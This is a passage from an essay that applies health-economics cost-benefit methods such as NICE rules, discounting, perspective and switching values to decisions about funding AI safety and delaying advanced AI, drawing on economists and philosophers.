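When γ is 1, the benefits of growth keep increasing forever, so discounting removes more of the gain than of the loss, and a less patient planner accepts less risk. When γ is 1.5, people soon become so rich that further growth adds almost nothing. The gain comes early, while extinction would destroy an already good life that stretches far into the future. Discounting therefore removes more of the loss, and a less patient planner generally accepts slightly more risk. Impatience has a much larger effect if extinction comes late. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the planner accepts extinction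 that is certain to happen in 118 years.

Growiec and Prettner call time preference a "double-edged sword" when the danger builds gradually, because discounting gives less weight to both the later risk and the later benefits of growth. Their figures for immediate extinction show a similar conflict, although the text says only that more patient people would accept a higher risk. That claim is true when γ is 1 but mostly false when γ is 1.5.

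The very low limits at γ = 1.5 also depend on how far people's consumption already exceeds the subsistence level, at which the model gives life no value. The model's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, so AI can improve their lives only a little. If they consumed 100 times the subsistence level instead, the acceptable risk at a 3 per cent discount rate would be 6 per cent, and if they consumed ten times that level, it would be 20 per cent. Counting longer lives would raise the acceptable risk further, because the model includes the extra consumption that AI brings but not any deaths it prevents.

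This model may count the risk of extinction twice. It includes a separate probability that humanity survives, but Growiec and Prettner say that the discount rate may also reflect people's fear of death or extinction. If that fear accounted for two percentage points of a 3 per cent rate, the correct rate would be 1 per cent. With γ at 1.5, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction would then fall from 0.28 to 0.22 per cent, and the earliest acceptable date for an extinction that is certain to happen would move from 196 to 613 years away.

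## Whose gains and losses should count?

Two analysts who use the same time horizon and discount rate can still reach opposite verdicts if one counts only a health service's costs and the other counts everyone's. The choice is wider in AI risk, where an analyst can count one country's citizens, everyone alive, or people who may never be born.

### Perspective in health care

NICE counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, on other people, mainly carers. But it counts only the costs that fall on the NHS and on personal social services, such as publicly funded home care. It leaves out productivity, which is what patients produce when they are well enough to work.

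NICE says this is because it does not set the NHS's budget and can only advise on using that budget efficiently. A patient who goes back to work adds to national income, but the hospital can't spend her wages on anyone else's treatment. Counting wages would also favour treatments for people with jobs, which would fit badly with NICE's rule that a QALY normally has the same weight whoever receives it.

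Supporters of a societal perspective reply that a narrow count misses costs that the health service shifts onto other people. A hospital saves money by sending a patient home early, but her daughter may have to take two weeks off work to look after her. NICE can agree with the government to consider some wider effects in a separate analysis, such as a reduction in crime from a treatment for drug misuse.

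The rule about carers matters when a treatment extends life. Suppose Treatment A's patient needs constant care, and caring for him lowers his wife's quality weight by 0.15. Over the two added years she loses 0.3 QALYs, which reduces A's total from 1.5 to 1.2. Treatment B also produces 1.2 QALYs and costs £2,400 less, so B is better at any threshold. A fair count would also include the wife's grief if her husband died two years sooner, which could reverse the order again. NICE asks for evidence that a condition substantially affects carers' quality of life, and for evidence of how the treatment affects carers.

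In the United States, the Second Panel asks for results from two perspectives, that of the health care sector and that of society. It also asks for an "impact inventory", a table that lists a treatment's effects and shows which ones each result includes, so that readers can see what the analysis omits.

| Effect | NICE's standard analysis | Second Panel, health care sector | Second Panel, society |
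|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Related medical care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated medical care in added years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patient's own payments for care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Travel, and patients' and carers' time | No | No | Yes |
| Productivity and non-medical consumption | No | No | Yes |
| Crime, schooling, housing, environment | No | No | Yes |

### What Americans would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk

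In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies a government's perspective to AI. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Agencies get such figures from how much money people accept for taking small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for a dangerous job. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that sum over the period comes to about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

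Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. That precedent supports a smaller figure than his 5 per cent. At the same rate, a 1 per cent risk would justify giving up about 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or 0.7 per cent a year over two decades. If the restrictions removed only part of the risk, the country gave up more GDP for each point of risk removed, but the rate would match his 5 per cent only if they removed less than a seventh of the risk.

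The 5 per cent is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending reduces the risk by an uncertain amount. In most of the cases he considers, the best amount to spend is at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. Across many random draws of the assumptions, the average is above 8 per cent. In some cases the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk by too little to be worth spending.

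An investor's blog post, *preventing the terminator scenario*, lists some of the results. In the main case, where spending can halve the risk over the next ten years, the United States should spend about four times its defence budget. Recommended spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and 5.9 per cent if spending can cut the risk by only a fifth. Counting future generations raises it to 29.5 per cent, but the case for spending a large amount does not depend on including them.

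(One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, gives $1.5 trillion as the top of a range of 1 to 8 per cent, but that is only about 5 per cent of GDP. Eight per cent would be about $2.3 trillion.)

Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who cannot stop AI and who cares about consumption for ever. Even if the risk of doom is only about 1 per cent, their planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate it. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be right, but their comparison assumes that the money buys complete safety. It shows how much safety is worth, but a government also needs to know how much safety its money would buy.

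### Would the next dollar pass?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, examine a list of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk of one at 1.85 per cent over the next decade. The average American's risk of dying in one is about 1 per cent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

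They expect the measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, this reduction in risk would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if discounted at 7 per cent over ten years. About 80 per cent of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

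These are cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, the Department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. But the size of the reduction is their own judgement. On the cautious inputs, the switching value is about 0.06 points.

A programme can also pass as a whole when part of it fails. Suppose the first $200 billion cuts the risk by 0.075 points and the second $200 billion by only 0.025. On the cautious inputs, the first half is worth $485 billion and the second only $162 billion, which is less than it costs, so the government should stop halfway. If the total reduction were 0.5 points, split the same way, the second half would be worth about $808 billion and would easily pass.

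The objection matters for AI because so little of the listed spending is for AI. Of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Their argument strongly supports spending $1 billion a year on AI safety, but it can't show that the next $10 billion would do as much good, let alone the hundreds of billions a year in Jones's results.

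In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, an American research institute, consider what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. In effect, they look for switching values. The disasters they cover range from industrial accidents to extinction.

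The size of the disaster matters a great deal. The next table illustrates this with invented costs, not results from the RAND report. It shows how far a $10 billion programme would have to lower the probability of one disaster to justify its cost, if the only benefit is American lives saved, valued at $10 million each.

| Disaster | American deaths | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 100 | Impossible, since the loss is only $1 billion |
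| Attack on the scale of 9/11 | 3,000 | 33 percentage points |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | 1.2 million | 0.08 points |
| Human extinction | 330 million | 0.0003 points |

A firm making the same calculation would count only its own losses. In a 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson describes how this can lead to too little protection. When AI failures spread through shared networks, a firm may decide that its own precautions are pointless because failures can still reach it through a less careful firm. He also argues that a country better prepared for AI accidents could gain an advantage over its rivals. The country would count that advantage as a benefit, but in a global count the rivals' losses would offset much of it.

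### Five thousand dollars or ten million?

The best global-health charities can save a life for about $5,000, for example by handing out mosquito nets, while a government may pay up to $10 million. These figures are consistent because the larger one reflects what people would give up to reduce their own risk of death, and the smaller one is the cost of saving someone with the cheapest good method available.

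Each figure suits a different decision. A government deciding whether to tax its citizens for their own protection can reasonably use the $10 million. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible with a fixed sum should use the $5,000, because that is what each life saved elsewhere would cost. NICE, like the donor, reasons from a fixed budget.

Whether Shulman and Thornley's programme seems worth funding can depend on whose gains and losses count. If it cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million people worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of an American agency, but 16 times the $5,000 it costs to save a life with bed nets. To match nets, the programme would have to cut the risk by 1.6 points, almost all of the 1.85 per cent. The AI part alone would have to cut it by only 0.04 points, so it could be more cost-effective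 than nets even if the rest of the programme was not. These sums ignore discounting, and they don't account for nets mostly saving young children, who have more years to live. Charities also couldn't spend $400 billion on nets at close to $5,000 per life saved.

Counting foreigners can also make a programme worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that cuts the risk by the same 0.1 points but costs $1 trillion. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

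### People who might never exist

These calculations count only people who are alive or soon will be. An impersonal view also counts people who would live later if humanity survives. The usual argument for it is that the future could contain an enormous number of people, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. Many people reject the last claim. They think a person who never exists has lost nothing, so failing to create a happy person is not bad for anyone.

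In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom applied the impersonal view and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. He reasoned that if people could one day settle other star systems and live happily there, every year of delay would lose a vast number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those possible lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them.

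If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of it is ten million years. If later dangers leave humanity only 500 more years on average, one point is five years, so the same rule gives a much shorter delay.

Existing people may have the opposite interest. A ten-year delay that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. But about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes in those ten years, and if superintelligence would have prevented most of those deaths, existing people would lose more lives than they gained. Jones found something similar in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where a planner who places little value on extra consumption will accept much more existential risk if AI also makes people live longer. His later calculations of safety spending avoid this problem because they cover measures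 that cost money but don't delay AI.

The table applies four perspectives to the three choices. The last column assumes that superintelligence would prevent most ordinary deaths and that the long future Bostrom described in 2003 is possible.

| Whose lives count | $400 billion to cut risk by 0.1 points | $1 trillion to cut risk by 0.1 points | Ten-year delay to cut risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
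| Americans alive today | Worthwhile | Too expensive | Not worthwhile |
| Everyone alive today | Worthwhile | Worthwhile if countries share the cost | Not worthwhile |
| Everyone alive today, with nets as the alternative | Nets are better | Nets are better | Does not apply |
| Everyone who might ever live | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to use the last row, because it would give them reason to demand extreme sacrifices from citizens for tiny reductions in risk. A government might cut pensions and medical care to pay researchers large salaries to stay out of mildly dangerous fields, or to build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from everyone else. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much safety, and that governments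 can still fund projects such as refuges for the sake of later generations when citizens are willing to pay for them.

This is a convincing account of what a democracy can do, but it doesn't show that future people don't matter morally. A voter could think they matter enormously and still agree that the state should not spend other people's money on that belief. The claim that little safety would be lost is also weaker for delay than for spending. In the table, the two perspectives lead to the same conclusion about the $400 billion but to different conclusions about the ten-year wait.

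Shulman and Thornley also warn against mixing the two perspectives. Someone might count trillions of future lives, calculate that a safety project saves each one for a few cents, and tell a government that the project passes the usual test of $10 million a life. If governments funded every project that passed this way, they would spend far more than most citizens would accept. The mistake resembles one Morton and colleagues found in health care, where analysts changed what the ratio included but kept the same threshold.

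### Suffering in gained time

An analyst who counts future lives would be inconsistent to count only the good ones. Survival also gives more time for war, torture and disease, for suffering among farmed and wild animals, and perhaps for suffering in AI systems, if they can suffer. Shulman and Thornley note that some people who care about the far future, such as the writer Magnus Vinding, prioritize preventing this suffering over ensuring that future generations exist.

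Medical evaluations can already count added time as a loss if it is bad enough for the person living it. The British survey values that NICE uses to calculate QALYs are negative for the worst states of health, which the public rates as worse than death. Two added years at a weight of −0.2 would count as a loss of 0.4 QALYs. Nobody has comparable values for a whole civilisation, so whether its added time counts as a gain or a loss depends heavily on how much weight suffering gets.

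Suppose the future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching it. One programme raises that chance by a percentage point. Another leaves that chance unchanged but would prevent a twentieth of the suffering. If a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness, the first programme is worth 0.9 units and the second 0.4. The second is worth more if suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, and the first becomes harmful if it counts more than ten times as much.

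There are several arguments for human survival, even for people who give suffering a lot of weight. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, and a richer and more knowledgeable society could remove much of the suffering. This gives hope for humans, but less for animals, because people have often farmed more of them in poor conditions as they became richer.

Human extinction would not necessarily end suffering either. Wild animals would go on living, and an AI system that had killed everyone might create new suffering or spread it beyond the Earth. Preventing an AI catastrophe could therefore reduce suffering as well as save lives.

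Extinction is also irreversible, whereas survivors who learn that the future will be mostly bad can try to improve it. This argument works only if the people in power then care about the suffering and can stop it, which might not be true under a dictatorship or an uncontrolled AI system.

People who disagree about how much weight to give suffering can still agree on some kinds of safety work. In the example, the second programme is worthwhile at any positive weight because it improves the future without making it longer. Research that makes AI systems less likely to be cruel, or that helps people recognise whether those systems can suffer, has a similar advantage, provided it does not make a catastrophe more likely.

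## Where should the boundary be drawn?

Two analysts can agree on how much a delay would lower the risk from AI and still disagree about whether to delay, because only one of them counts the people who would die during it. They would disagree less if they accepted the same rules for what to count before seeing the figures. Health economists have already written most of these rules, although some apply to AI only by inference.

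| Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Count every effect that differs between the options, whatever its label | The expert panel of van Lier and colleagues, for costs. Applying it to risks and delays is an inference. |
| Count a cost if you count the benefit it produces | Nyman. Applying it to dangers in gained time is an inference. |
| Use one horizon for both options, long enough to show all important differences, and report shorter ones beside it | NICE, except that reporting several horizons is an inference. |
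| Keep the chance of survival out of the discount rate | Bostrom does this in his own model. Making it a general rule is an inference. |
| State the perspective and show excluded effects separately | The American Second Panel. |
| Write down every exception and the reason for it | NICE. |

### How the rules work

The panel advised analysts to include every category of cost in which they expect treatments to differ. In AI policy, this includes measures not usually thought of as a pause. Bostrom points out that chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably all slow AI a little, even if governments adopt them for other reasons. A delay caused by a data-centre tax has the same consequences as the same delay ordered by a safety regulator, even though a finance ministry might call it a side effect.

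Nyman's rule matches costs to benefits. By extension, an analyst who counts the extra years AI might give people should also count the dangers of those years. Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy assumes no later catastrophes. If other dangers continued to pose a 0.2 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, life expectancy would be about 370 years.

NICE requires a time horizon long enough to reflect all important differences in costs or outcomes between treatments. For treatments that affect survival, this means a lifetime horizon. Analysts can justify a shorter one if the treatments do not differ in mortality and their other differences appear within a relatively short period.

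The time horizon also has to be the same for deaths during a delay and deaths in a catastrophe. An opponent of delay might count each death during the delay as 1,400 lost years, because AI would have extended the person's life by that much, but count each death in a catastrophe as only the 40 years that people have left without AI. A one-year delay would then have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 26 percentage points to be worthwhile. If both kinds of death count as 1,400 lost years, a reduction of less than one percentage point is enough.

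HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* includes 1 per cent a year in the discount rate for the chance of catastrophe. An analysis that already includes that chance should leave out this allowance to avoid counting the risk twice. According to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*, appraisals that look more than 50 years ahead should include an extra test at a rate without pure time preference, but that rate still contains the allowance for catastrophe. An evaluation of AI risk needs a test that removes the catastrophe allowance, and it may keep pure time preference.

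Exceptions are acceptable if readers can see them. For example, when a diagnostic test reveals something that changes the cost of treating an unrelated disease, NICE tells analysts to put the change in a separate analysis and to explain and justify it.

### A ledger for a one-year delay

Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year takes d percentage points off the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The switching value is the smallest d that makes the delay worthwhile, and it depends on what the analyst counts.

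| What the analyst counts | If AI would prevent every ordinary death | If AI would prevent a tenth of them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI only | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |
| Ordinary deaths too | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| Other catastrophes too, at 0.2% a year | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| The same in life-years, if each life saved lasts ten more years | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| The same in life-years, if people could live 1,400 years | 0.88 | 0.74 |
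| Everyone who might ever live | 0.20 | 0.20 |

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die in a year, or 0.76 per cent. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.76 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it allows. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, the threshold falls to 0.076 points. These figures still apply if AI takes time to produce cures. If the cures would arrive ten years after launch, a one-year delay moves them from year ten to year eleven, and the people who die during that year miss out on them.

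A war or an engineered pandemic could also kill everyone during the extra year. If AI would have removed that danger, the yearly risk of such a catastrophe raises the switching value by the same amount. Trammell's guess of 1 per cent a century adds 0.01 percentage points. The table uses a much more pessimistic 0.2 per cent a year. At that rate, other catastrophes add less to the switching value than ordinary deaths do if AI would prevent every ordinary death, but much more if it would prevent a tenth of them.

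Counting life-years instead of deaths can favor either side. People who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, while a catastrophe would also kill the young. Suppose AI would give each dying person ten more years, which raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 50. The delay then means a loss of 620 million life-years, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 410 billion. If we count only ordinary deaths, d would need to be only 0.15 points. Including other catastrophes raises this to 0.35.

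If AI could restore everyone to youth, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, so most of this difference would disappear. The switching value is 0.88 points rather than 0.96 because about six million people would still die each year at the lower death rate.

With a one-in-ten chance of such medicine, the switching value falls only to 0.74 points. The expected loss from ordinary deaths is a tenth as large, but the expected loss from a catastrophe also shrinks, because average remaining life expectancy falls from 1,400 years to 176.

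If future generations count and the future could last a billion years, delaying AGI is worthwhile whenever it removes more extinction risk than it adds. Bostrom reports a similar result from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, where the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

A delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point passes in every row. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research achieves this much, but nobody has measured it. If the true figure is half a point, the result depends on the row. In the column where AI would prevent every death, the delay fails if the analyst counts deaths and passes if they count future generations.

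### Launch risk and the horizon

The table treats the risk of the launch as small. If the launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, AI has only an 80 per cent chance of preventing the ordinary deaths, and the switching value for those deaths falls from 0.76 to about 0.6 points.

A one-year delay also postpones any catastrophe that the launch would cause, which gives everyone another year of life first. If AI would add only ten years to each life it saved, and leaving other catastrophes aside, that extra year can justify the delay once the launch risk is above about 7 per cent, even if researchers learn nothing from it.

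With 1,400-year lives, the value of the extra year depends heavily on the time horizon. At a launch risk of 20 per cent, and again leaving other catastrophes aside, the delay has to lower the risk by 0.53 percentage points to be worthwhile if every future year counts. If only the next 20 years count, the delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve safety, because one year is a twentieth of the time counted.

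### Later decisions

A temporary pause might never end. If AI would give people 1,400 years of life instead of 40, each 1 per cent chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent raises the switching value by almost one percentage point, which is more than all the ordinary deaths during that year add.

By the commitment argument from health economics, an analyst could leave out the chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent, since extending it would be a separate decision. But the safety gain also depends on later decisions, because researchers have to use the year well and companies have to adopt what they learn. An analyst who assumes that these decisions will go well but ignores the chance of a permanent pause is counting only the later decisions that favour delay. It is better to give each later decision a probability, including the decision to extend the pause.

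How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom expects little danger of permanence when a leading company uses up its lead, because the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement against AI rather than from officials' technical judgement. A strictly enforced international ban is riskier still, because development could not continue in any country. However, it may also be the only kind of pause that lasts a full year, so a pause that does more for safety can also be more likely to become permanent.

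Plans that depend on safety test results raise the same problem. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on what they learn. If a company would launch regardless of the results, an analyst should not count the benefit of waiting after a failed test.

### Effects that could go either way

Some effects are so uncertain that nobody knows whether they are good or bad. Philosophers call this cluelessness. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) discusses Hilary Greaves's account of it. In one of her examples, someone helps an old lady across the road and slightly delays other people's journeys. The delay changes which children those people later conceive, and so who is alive centuries from now. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. There is no more reason to expect better people to result from helping than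 from walking on, so the effect cancels out when comparing the expected values of the two actions.

Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. There are reasons to think the unforeseeable effects of one action are better than another's and reasons to think they are worse, but no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a donation that saves children from malaria. The donation may increase the population, which could be good or bad, and this effect could be larger than the benefit to the children.

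Friederich relates the difference to how easily small changes in circumstances would break the link between an action and its effect. The old lady's helper affects who is born only because many other details of the day happened as they did. A link that would survive many such changes is more likely to produce complex cluelessness. By this test, an analyst can ignore a delay's effect on which babies are born, but not its effect on competition between the United States and China. Friederich also doubts that aiming directly at the distant future avoids the problem, because such efforts may backfire and their effects are hard to predict.

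*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of a similar donation. Giving to a malaria charity produces 10 units of good for a child it saves, while paying for a sick child's wish produces 1. In either case, future generations gain 50 units unless resources run out, in which case they lose 100. The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent after the wish and between 30 and 80 per cent after the malaria donation. The total expected value is therefore 6 units for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the malaria donation.

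The malaria donation is better if it leaves the chance of running out of resources below a switching value of 36 per cent. The plausible range includes values on both sides of this threshold, so the analysis does not rank the two donations. If the range were only 30 to 35 per cent, the malaria donation would be better across the whole range, even though its exact effect on the future would still be unknown.

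The same test works for the delay. Suppose a delay lowers AI risk by one point and the switching value is 0.76, which leaves a margin of 0.24. If rivals' reactions could change the risk by at most 0.1 points in either direction, the delay is worthwhile however they react. If they could change it by 0.5 points, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how they react.

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means setting aside the beneficiaries for whom nobody can say which option is better. In the example, this removes future generations and leaves the malaria donation ahead by 10 units to 1. Removing people one at a time can favour an option that is worse however events turn out, so they prefer a version that uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Both versions can produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but they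 describe a way of making a series of choices that avoids the resulting traps.

Bracketing gives a principled reason to leave an effect out, but it doesn't help much with rivals' reactions to a pause. A war between rival states would harm people alive now, so setting aside future generations would not remove the uncertainty.

The philosophical debate is still open. *Announcing*, the notice for a 2026 essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions do more good overall. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays but the judges had not significantly changed their minds. The judges' unchanged views are weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and he and a second judge, Jesse Clifton, had helped write *Bracketing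 Cluelessness*.

Elliott Thornley argued in the winning essay that someone who cannot find the best action can still rule out actions that are not best on any plausible set of probabilities. For instance, in all four scenarios in Gan's comparison of pacing rules, a pause that gives all the compute to customers reduces risk less than one that gives the freed compute to safety research. A regulator interested only in risk can reject the first kind of pause without knowing which scenario is true. Clifton objected that an action can be best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another. One view might favour staying at a relatively responsible AI company, and another might favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

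### Choosing a boundary to get a result

An analyst has plenty of room to choose the answer by choosing what to include in the ledger. If d is half a point, a campaigner for a pause could count only AI risk, while an AI company could also count ordinary deaths, and both calculations would be correct. An analyst could also switch methods between cases, counting ordinary deaths against a pause but leaving them out when safety rules slow a rival.

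Fixing the boundary before anyone knows the results makes it harder to choose one that favours a preferred result. NICE drafts a scope for each evaluation, which sets out the question and what the evaluation will include. It then consults interested parties and holds a workshop before finalising the scope. A company can argue for a wider boundary during this process, before the committee meets.

A shared rulebook also helps, because an analyst who departs from it has to explain why. In Britain, the devolved governments have adopted one such rulebook, *The Green Book 2026*, and charities may have to follow it when they bid for central government money. AI policy needs a similar rulebook, with a standard set of rows like those in the ledger. Analysts could still argue for one row, but readers would see the others.

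### Narrow remits

Many decision-makers are responsible for only some of the effects of their choices. A regulator responsible only for AI catastrophes would approve a one-year delay that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 820,000 lives on average, but up to 62 million people whom AI might have saved would die during the delay. A health ministry responsible only for ordinary deaths would reject any delay, no matter how much safer it made the launch.

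An organisation's remit is a good reason to leave out effects on other organisations, but not effects within the remit. Van Baal and colleagues point out that NICE's definition of cost-effectiveness covers the wider group of NHS patients as well as those who receive the new treatment. Even NICE's narrow perspective therefore gives it a reason to count unrelated care.

A threshold can account for effects outside the scope of a decision. NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, for example, accounts for the patients who lose care when the NHS funds a new drug. A parliament could similarly tell an AI regulator to approve a year's delay only if the delay lowered the risk by some minimum amount. The regulator would then need to estimate only the safety gain, and elected politicians would decide how to weigh the deaths, the other dangers and the interests of future generations when they set the minimum.

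### When a narrow boundary is safe

There is a serious case for counting fewer effects. Each extra effect needs an estimate, and a poor estimate can outweigh a good one. In the ledger, for instance, the value of preventing ordinary deaths depends heavily on a guess about how long AI could make people live. More assumptions also give a dishonest analyst more ways to change the result. A short, fixed list of effects makes evaluations easier to compare and check, and lets people hold an organisation responsible for effects it can control.

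These are good reasons to leave out an effect that could not change the decision, but weaker reasons to leave out one that could. Omitting an effect treats its value as zero, which may be the worst available guess.

A narrow boundary is safe when the omitted effects are the same for every option. In a NICE cost-comparison analysis, a company can leave out health effects and compare only costs if its new drug is likely to provide health benefits similar to or greater than those of an approved drug, at similar or lower cost. NICE checks this assumption by looking at costs that stem from health outcomes, such as the cost of treating side effects. If these differ substantially, the drugs may be less similar than they seem, and the company has to justify the difference.

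Two one-year AI pauses starting on the same date involve nearly the same number of ordinary deaths, so an analyst can choose between them without counting those deaths. But the analyst must count them to judge whether either pause is worthwhile.

Official definitions of a switching value have not always covered both whether to fund a proposal and which option to choose. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* quotes the 2018 Green Book, whose definition included both a decision not to fund the recommended option and a switch to another one. The 2020 definition mentioned only a proposal that became "pointless". An analyst who followed it literally could miss an omitted effect that changed which option was best.

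A narrow boundary is also safe when the omitted effects are too small to reach a switching value. Ord's estimate for natural dangers such as asteroids adds about 0.0001 points to the harm from a year's delay. Ordinary deaths account for 0.76 points, so no plausible correction to Ord's figure would matter. The test should use the largest plausible value of each omitted effect, since an effect with a small best estimate may still have a wide range.

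Small effects can also add up. If a delay passes by 0.24 points, an analyst could omit one harm worth 0.05 points without changing the decision, but five such harms would total 0.25 points and reverse it.
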